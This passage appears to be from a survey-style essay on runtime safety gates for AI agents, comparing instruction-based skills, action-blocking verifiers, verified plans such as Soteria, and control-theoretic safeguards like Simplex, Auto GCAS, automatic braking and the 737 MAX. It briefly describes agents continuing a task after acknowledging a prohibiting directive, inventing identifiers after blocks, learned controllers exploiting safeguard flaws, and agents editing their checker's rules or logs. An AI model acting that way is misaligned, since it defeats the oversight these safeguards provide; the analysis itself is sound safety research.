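A "skill" is a written directive, such as an instruction to refuse to archive sensitive system folders. AutoSkills inserts up to eight of them into a file called SOUL.md, which the software loads at the start of the session, so the model reads them alongside the user's request and the rest of its input. The model can acknowledge a directive and still continue the task another way, which Li and colleagues saw in many of the failures. An external checker can stop the command itself, regardless of the model's reasoning.

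ControlBench is therefore good evidence against relying on instructions, but it provides little evidence about gates. Li and colleagues describe no component in any of the three settings that had to approve an action before it ran. A gate would also have difficulty with these tasks, because an agent lists files and reads logs both when it gathers information and when it fixes a fault.

Even the small benefit of the skills is uncertain. The unprotected agent ran in a different environment, with 900 seconds per session instead of 600 and up to eight retries instead of five. The extra time gave it more opportunity to do harm. The tasks may also measure refusal more than obedience, since the published examples are risky requests split into harmless-looking steps, and none contains an order to stop.

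### Blocking with newer models

Nobody appears to have repeated the verifier-tax experiment with frontier models. But several groups have put external gates in front of newer models on similar customer-service tasks, and most found little or no tax.

The clearest gain appears in *Reason Less, Verify More* (2026), which tested four coded checks on 50 tasks. With a cheap model, the checks raised success from 29.6% to 42.0%, and from 30.8% to 43.1% in a larger repeat. Most of the improvement came on tasks where a check fired. With GPT-5.2, success rose from 61.2% to 71.6%, but the researchers ran that comparison only once and call it suggestive.

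*NOMOS* (2026) offers an explanation for how blocking actions can improve task results. If an airline agent wrongly cancels a booking, the database is wrong and the task has failed. Blocking the cancellation gives the agent another chance. In that study, the gate improved airline results. Retail results were slightly lower, but the differences could be due to chance.

A gate could also cause harm by blocking correct actions. *How Strongly Should Task State Influence an LLM Agent?* (2026) checked this by running the 49 database changes in an airline benchmark's reference solutions through the gate's rules, which blocked none of them. In ten cases the agent passed a task without the gate and failed it with the gate. The gate had refused nothing in six of those cases, so those six failures were due to ordinary variation between runs.

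By one measure, agents still rarely recover after a block. In *LEANGUARD* (2026), agents met the missing requirement and repeated the call successfully for only 5.5% of denied actions. Telling them why the gate blocked the action, as Claude Code's auto mode does, raised this to 9.1%. Overall success rose from 68.9% to 70.9%, which could be due to chance.

A low recovery rate is not always bad, though, because many denied actions should never happen. In one of Sah and colleagues' episodes, a customer insisted they had booked a flight ten hours earlier, but the record showed they had booked it more than 24 hours earlier. The verifier blocked the refund, and the agent responded correctly by explaining the policy and passing the customer to a human.

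Designers must also decide what happens when an agent cannot find an acceptable action. The gate in *GuardianAgentBench* (2026) keeps the call blocked and sends a person the full history. In the simulated sales negotiations of *Organizational Control Layer* (2026), the seller may revise a rejected offer once, and takes no action that round if the revision is also rejected. Of 50 negotiations, 42 included a successful revision and ended in a valid agreement.

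An agent can obey every prohibition and still leave its task incomplete. *CRM-Agent-Bench* (2026) examined 2,640 attempts at business tasks with explicit prohibitions. The agents broke no prohibitions in 91.2% of attempts, but they both obeyed the prohibitions and completed everything required in only 66.8%.

### A verified plan as the way back

If a gate only blocks unsafe actions, the agent must work out how to recover on its own. In a database task from *The Detour Is the Danger* (2026), blocking alone prevented unsafe access but left the task unfinished, whereas an agent with trusted recovery guidance switched to a restricted, read-only view and completed it. ReGuard learned to recover through training, while in *SOTERIA* (He, Desai and colleagues, 2026) the agent works out a permitted route before it acts.

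People first use a language model to help turn the written policy into logical formulas. For each request, the model writes a plan as a small program with branches. To cancel a flight, for example, the plan might look up the booking, confirm that the passenger hasn't flown any part of it, check the booking's age, and then cancel or refuse. A program verifier checks that every call meets its tool's conditions, that the plan can't get stuck, and that every path through it follows the policy. If the plan leaves out the check for flown flights, the verifier rejects it and the model tries again, up to eight times.

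While the agent works, a monitor checks each call against the same formulas. The agent may depart from the plan, but if it tries to cancel too early, the monitor blocks the call. The agent can then consult the remaining steps of the plan, make the missing check and try the cancellation again. If no plan passes every check, Soteria uses the best partly verified one and relies on the monitor for the remaining checks.

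Planning ahead also helps enforce requirements to do something later, such as reading a file back after writing it. According to Schneider's theory, a monitor that can only halt an agent cannot enforce these requirements, but a verifier can reject a plan that omits the later step.

The researchers tested Soteria on 50 airline tasks, 114 retail tasks and 43 tasks from Toolathlon, a benchmark of long computer jobs such as managing files and editing documents. Each cell gives the share of tasks completed without breaking a rule, first with no safeguard, then with AgentSpec, then with Soteria.

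| Model | Airline | Retail | Toolathlon |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 34.0%, 50.0%, 60.0% | 20.2%, 19.3%, 35.1% | 2.3%, 0.0%, 11.6% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 28.0%, 36.0%, 62.0% | 34.2%, 32.5%, 45.6% | 2.3%, 0.0%, 16.3% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 30.0%, 26.0%, 70.0% | 31.6%, 29.8%, 56.1% | 4.7%, 2.3%, 9.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 52.0%, 56.0%, 88.0% | 46.5%, 37.7%, 90.4% | 11.6%, 9.3%, 18.6% |

AgentSpec, which blocks without a plan, raised safe success on airline tasks for three of the four models and lowered it on retail tasks for all four. It let some violations through, so this was not a test of perfect blocking.

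Soteria's agents broke no rules, but the scoring used the same rules that the monitor enforces. He et al. also corrected some rules and added others while auditing the results. A fairer comparison is how many tasks the agents completed by the benchmarks' own standards, ignoring the rules. On that measure, adding Soteria raised Opus 4.6's score from 64.0% to 88.0% on airline tasks and from 53.5% to 90.4% on retail tasks, but lowered it from 30.2% to 18.6% on Toolathlon.

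Much of the retail gain came from guidance rather than safety. Without a plan, Opus made the necessary database change in only 57% of the tasks that required one and handed 23 tasks to a human.

In the most direct test of whether blocking helps, the researchers added Soteria's parts one at a time on the airline tasks. With a plan but no monitor, Gemini 3 Flash completed 62% of tasks, but only 38% without breaking a rule. With the monitor, it still completed 62%, all of them safely. Adding the monitor took GPT-5.4-mini from 54% completed and 50% completed safely to 60% for both. In this setting, blocking turned unsafe successes into safe ones. The researchers did not test the monitor without a plan, so we can't tell how much the recovery path contributed.

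Soteria's advantage over plain blocking may be smaller than the table suggests. Over five runs of GPT-5.4-mini on the airline tasks, with three planning retries instead of eight, Soteria averaged 50.8% and AgentSpec 48.0%, a difference that could be due to chance. On airline and retail tasks, Soteria also cost 1.7 to 6.7 times as much per task as using no safeguard, because it writes a new plan each time the customer replies. On Toolathlon, where one plan is enough, it was cheaper for all four models.

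### What "very low" certainty means

The systematic review by Dantas and colleagues lists the verifier tax among its nine principal claims. On GRADE, a scale developed for medical research, seven of the nine, including this one, received the lowest rating, "very low", and the other two received "moderate". "Very low" means that the true figure is likely, though not certain, to differ substantially from the reported one.

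The review starts each claim at "high" and lowers it one level for each of these problems that applies: weaknesses in the studies, conflicting results, test conditions far from real use, and too little data. The claim about the verifier tax lost three levels because Sah and colleagues released a single configuration and gave no confidence intervals for the 94% and 5% figures, they tested only simulated customer service, and no other group has repeated the work.

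The ratings don't favour the critics of enforcement. The claim that runtime enforcement achieves 100% conformance is also rated "very low", although Agent-C's proof supports it and GRADE was not designed to assess proofs. The two claims rated "moderate" are that none of 16 agents scored above 60% on a broad safety benchmark, and that language models usually write logical formulas with valid syntax.

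Dantas and colleagues write that "Enforcement reduces SSR" (the safe success rate), but the study's own results don't show this. The review also suggests that the rate is low because agents invent identifiers after a block closes the legitimate route. But invented identifiers were also common in the baseline, where no verifier blocked anything.

The review also has weaknesses. One person selected the studies. When three of the authors repeated the search in September 2026, they found eleven eligible papers that the review had missed. GRADE normally starts observational studies at "low" rather than "high". Dantas and colleagues suggest that readers who prefer this stricter standard should lower every rating by one level, which would leave no claim above "low".

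A better test would give one frontier model the same tasks with no gate, with a strict gate, and with a strict gate plus a verified plan. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in safe success from 50% to 60%, researchers would need about 390 independent tasks in each group, far more than these studies used (the airline set has 50).

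## Whether results from aircraft and vehicles carry over

Researchers have tested verified recovery plans like Soteria's only on benchmarks, but aircraft and cars have had automatic recovery systems for years. Supporters of control-theoretic methods cite the record of these systems as a reason to build similar safeguards for AI. That record is good, but it comes from machines that are much easier to predict and measure than most AI systems.

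### An untrusted controller with a trusted backup

Many of these safeguards resemble a design called Simplex, which has a high-performance controller that nobody fully trusts, a simple backup controller, and a switch that chooses which one operates the physical system. According to *A Component-Based Simplex Architecture for High-Assurance Cyber-Physical Systems* (2017), the design was about twenty years old, and engineers traditionally certify the backup and the switch in advance. *S3A* (2012) describes the principle as "using simplicity to control complexity" and lists pacemakers, remote-controlled cars and aircraft electronics among the design's uses.

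The switch has to act while the backup can still prevent an accident. Take a warehouse robot that is driving towards a wall, with a backup controller that simply brakes. At speed v and braking rate a, the robot needs a distance of v²/(2a) to stop, so the switch must keep

d ≥ v²/(2a)

where d is the distance to the wall. At 2 metres per second, with brakes that remove 1 metre per second every second, the robot needs 2 metres. At twice the speed it needs 8.

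Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2021), in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, describe a more general method for machines whose stopping distance has no simple formula. Before each action, the software does three things:

1. It predicts the state that the proposed action would lead to.
2. It simulates the backup controller from that state.
3. It allows the action if the simulated path stays safe and ends somewhere the machine can remain safe indefinitely, such as at a standstill. Otherwise the backup takes over at once.

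If the machine starts with a workable backup plan, it will always have one, because the switch allows only actions that leave such a plan available. This holds whatever the untrusted controller does, but the proof assumes that the simulation is accurate. If a wet floor halves the robot's braking and the simulation doesn't account for it, a switch that acts 2 metres from the wall will let the robot hit it at about 1.4 metres per second.

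Simulating the backup before every action also takes computing power. Engineers can instead calculate a safe set in advance, but it is usually smaller than necessary, so the backup takes over when it doesn't need to. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026) describes this as a continuing problem for small onboard computers.

### Thirteen pilots

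The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) applies this method to fighter aircraft, treating the pilot as the untrusted controller. The software repeatedly simulates one recovery manoeuvre, in which the jet rolls its wings level and pulls up at five times the force of gravity. It compares the simulated path with a digital map of the terrain. If the path would come too close to the ground, the software flies the manoeuvre itself.

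In May 2016 a student pilot over Arizona passed out during a hard turn. His F-16 fell from over 17,000 feet to under 8,000 in less than ten seconds, while his instructor shouted over the radio for him to recover. The jet's automatic ground collision avoidance system (Auto GCAS) pulled it out of the dive less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* reports that the system has saved 13 pilots and 12 F-16s since it entered service in late 2014, and that it is fitted to over 600 US Air Force F-16s. An older count in the Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* is 12 pilots and 11 aircraft. Both organisations helped develop the system. In a case like the one in 2016, it's fairly clear that the aircraft would have crashed without it. But a list of saves leaves out any crashes the system failed to prevent, so it doesn't give a success rate.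 For that, the Air Force would have to compare crashes per flight hour before and after it fitted the system.

The designers gave top priority to doing no harm, then to not interfering with the pilot, and only then to preventing collisions. *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System design, integration, & flight test* likewise ranks avoiding nuisances above recovering the aircraft. Both rankings put preventing crashes lower because pilots can turn the system off. One pilot told researchers that a single false pull-up would probably lead pilots to do so.

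To find out what pilots would accept, researchers in 1995 had them fly towards the ground at various speeds and angles and start a recovery when they no longer felt comfortable waiting. From the results, the designers decided that a recovery is not a nuisance if it starts less than 1.5 seconds before the last possible moment. Neither Lockheed Martin nor Hobbs and colleagues report how often the system has pulled up unnecessarily in service, so there is better public evidence of its benefits than of its drawbacks.

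The tolerable rate of false alarms depends heavily on the setting. Auto mode's false positive rate of 0.4% is manageable for a coding agent, which can try again. A flight system with the same error rate and ten independent checks a second would take over the controls about every 25 seconds.

### Half as many rear-end crashes

Automatic emergency braking offers stronger statistical evidence because researchers can compare cars that have it with cars that don't. MITRE's *A Study on Real-world Effectiveness of Model Year 2015–2023 ADAS* (2025) linked equipment records for 98 million vehicles with 21.2 million police-reported crashes in 16 US states.

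The researchers used only crash records to estimate each group's exposure to danger. They counted how often cars ran into the vehicle in front, which automatic braking should prevent, and how often cars of the same kind were hit from behind, which the braking should not affect.

| | Hit the vehicle in front | Hit from behind | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| With automatic braking | 115,248 | 364,432 | 0.32 |
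| Without it | 467,649 | 618,350 | 0.76 |

Dividing 0.32 by 0.76 gives 0.42, a raw reduction of 58%. But cars with automatic braking tend to be newer, and their drivers may differ. After adjusting for differences including age, weather and speed limit, MITRE estimated a reduction of 49%, with a 95% confidence interval of 48% to 50%. The estimated reduction rose from 46% for the 2015–2017 models to 52% for the 2021–2023 models.

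The researchers knew whether a car had automatic braking but not whether it was switched on, which could make the system look less effective than it is. Unnecessary braking could make it look more effective if it caused more cars to be hit from behind, because those crashes would enlarge the comparison group. But even if automatic braking made such crashes 5% more common, the true reduction would still be about 46%.

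Braking systems designed to detect pedestrians had a much smaller benefit against a less predictable hazard, reducing crashes with pedestrians and other people outside vehicles by 9%. Ordinary automatic braking was also less effective in the dark, on wet roads and on bends. So even a well-tested safeguard can become much less effective when hazards are harder to detect or the vehicle is harder to stop.

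### When the pilot is a neural network

In both of these systems, the safeguard supervises a person. Evidence that it also works with a learned controller comes mainly from simulation. In *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (2021), Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues used neural networks to fly groups of simulated F-16s. The networks sometimes gave unsafe commands, but the switch prevented every collision, as the researchers had proved it would.

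Their design doesn't require engineers to verify the backup controller in advance either. The backup generates an escape path, and the software checks it before allowing the next action. If the backup fails to find a new safe path, the aircraft follows the last path that passed the check. Both controllers can therefore be neural networks, as long as the checker and its model of the aircraft are correct.

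Learned controllers have also flown a real jet, the X-62A, a modified F-16. Edwards Air Force Base reports that they fought mock dogfights against crewed F-16s during a programme of 21 test flights, coming within 2,000 feet at 1,200 miles per hour. In 2026 the aircraft made 27 autonomous interceptions over eight flights, according to DefenseScoop (2026). But a safety pilot is always aboard (FlightGlobal), and in a recent missile-evasion test the crew stood ready to intervene (Army Recognition). The backup in these accounts is a human, so they are good evidence that learned controllers can fly under supervision but little evidence about automatic switches.

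A learned controller may also be more likely than a person to exploit flaws in a safeguard. Pilots have no reason to look for errors in Auto GCAS's terrain map, but a controller trained by trial and error might find one and use it if that improved its score. The Simplex proof covers even a hostile controller, but only while the simulation matches reality.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

Hobbs and colleagues warn that a safeguard adds parts that can fail. On the Boeing 737 MAX, an automatic system intended to improve the aircraft's handling near a stall helped cause two crashes that killed 346 people. The system was a correction loop rather than a Simplex switch, but it could also take control from the pilots.

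The system, MCAS, pushed the nose down when a sensor indicated that the aircraft was meeting the oncoming air at too steep an angle. The aircraft had two such sensors, but MCAS used only one at a time. On Lion Air flight 610 in October 2018, a faulty sensor triggered MCAS more than 20 times while the pilots struggled to pull up. On Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 the following March, another faulty sensor triggered MCAS four times.

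Boeing had already built a more cautious version of MCAS for a military tanker. It used at least two sensors, pushed the nose down only once per activation, and let pilots override it by pulling back on the stick. On the 737 MAX, pilots had to carry out a separate procedure to override MCAS, and Boeing had obtained permission to leave the system out of their flight manual.

The US regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), had certified the aircraft in March 2017. *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), a report by the Democratic staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, explains how the aircraft was certified despite the problem. By November 2016, the FAA had delegated 79 of the 91 certification plans to Boeing. Earlier that year, Boeing had increased the maximum distance MCAS could move part of the tail, from 0.6 degrees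 to 2.5, and allowed it to operate at lower speeds. Some certification documents still described the weaker version. Boeing says it told the FAA about the change many times.

Boeing had internal warnings about MCAS. In 2012 one of its test pilots took more than ten seconds to respond to a false activation in a simulator and found the result "catastrophic". Boeing didn't share that finding with the FAA. In December 2015 a Boeing employee authorised to do certification work for the FAA asked whether MCAS was vulnerable to the failure of a single sensor.

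The crashes are strong evidence against trusting either a controller or an audit alone. MCAS responded to a false reading as designed, and regulators certified the design even though it depended on one sensor. Comparing both sensors would have dealt with the immediate fault, and an independent examiner with an accurate description of the design could have required that comparison. Boeing later changed MCAS to use both sensors. The designers of Auto GCAS anticipated this kind of failure and made the system stay off when a component it relies on fails.

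An AI company could repeat the certification mistake by testing a coding agent's permission gate and then giving the agent access to live databases without redoing the safety analysis.

### Five conditions

Ground avoidance and emergency braking work well when engineers know how the machine will respond to its controls, sensors can measure the facts that matter, the hazard is known in advance, a safe fallback exists, and there is enough time to use it. The 737 MAX crashes followed a failure of measurement. The table applies these five conditions to three kinds of AI system.

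| Condition | Warehouse robot | Coding agent | Chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known dynamics | Mostly: engineers can test its brakes and weight | Partly: software has exact rules, but a command may run unfamiliar code | No: nobody can reliably predict how a user will react |
| Measurable state | Mostly, though a shelf may hide a person | Partly: local files, yes; other companies' systems, often not | The text, yes; the user's beliefs and health, no |
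| Known hazard | Yes, for collisions | Some, such as deleting a database; others depend on what the user meant | A few, such as instructions for making a weapon |
| Safe fallback | Usually stopping, unless it would drop a load or fall over | Often pausing or restoring a copy, but nobody can recall a leaked password | Often refusing, though this may harm someone in a crisis |
| Enough time | Yes, if its speed is limited | Usually, if the software can hold the command | Yes for one reply, but harm may build up over months |

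The warehouse robot is the most similar to an aircraft. A warehouse can also bring real conditions closer to the engineers' model by marking out lanes, keeping people away from them and limiting the robot's speed. The results would carry over less well to a robot that helps elderly people at home, because it has to work close to people and can't always stop safely while lifting someone.

Software can hold a coding agent's command for as long as a check takes, which is a large advantage over a falling F-16 that nobody can pause. It can also run the command on a copy first, as Caper does. Simplex therefore suits actions that stay inside the copy. It suits messages and purchases less well, because they affect people and systems that the software can't restore.

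An agent with broad permissions might also alter its own safeguard by editing the checker's rules or logs. A pilot can switch Auto GCAS off but can't rewrite it in flight. *S3A* describes a version of Simplex that runs the switch and the backup on a separate chip from the untrusted controller. A company could similarly run the checker on a machine that the agent can't reach. Without that separation, the claim that Simplex works with any controller does not hold.

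Whether these results carry over to a chatbot depends on the harm the company wants to prevent. An output classifier that replaces instructions for a listed weapon with a refusal works much like Simplex, though it may misjudge some replies. We can learn very little from the record of emergency braking about how to prevent a lonely user from becoming dependent on the chatbot. There may be no single unsafe reply to block, the relevant facts are outside the conversation, and ending the conversation could make things worse.

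### Learned models and the price of uncertainty

Control theorists can reply that engineers don't need exact equations or perfect sensors, because they can learn a model from data and estimate how wrong it might be. If tests suggest that the robot's braking rate lies between 0.5 and 1, engineers can design the switch for 0.5 and have it keep 4 metres clear instead of 2. If the distance sensor may be wrong by half a metre, they can add that to the gap. Hobbs and colleagues describe the general method, in which the software checks that every future allowed by a known range of uncertainty is safe.

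This is a good reply for many robots, but the extra caution means the robot now has to slow down 4.5 metres from a wall, so it may be unable to work at full speed in a narrow aisle.

The guarantee also becomes weaker if the limit on the model's error holds only with some probability. Let δ be the chance that the error exceeds its limit at any one step. Over n steps,

chance of at least one such error ≤ nδ

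If δ is one in 1,000 and a task takes 1,000 steps, this upper limit is 100%, which is uninformative. For a limit of 1%, δ would have to be one in 100,000. By the rule of three, engineers would need about 300,000 independent trials without an excessive error to establish that with 95% confidence from testing alone.

Commercial aviation has a far stricter standard, allowing the most serious failures no more than about once in a billion flight hours. Confirming that by testing alone would take around three billion hours without a failure, or about 340 years for 1,000 aircraft flying day and night. Engineers therefore rely heavily on analysis, such as calculating the chance that two independent parts fail together. There is no comparable way to establish such small probabilities for a learned model of human behaviour.

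Even a well-measured error rate applies only to situations like those in the data. A robot that learned to brake on dry floors may do badly on ice. The problem is worse for a chatbot because some users deliberately search for inputs its developers never tested.

A learned sensor can make up for a poor instrument, but engineers need something to check it against. They can check a robot's estimate of its position with a tape measure, but they have no comparable way to check a sensor that detects manipulation by a chatbot.
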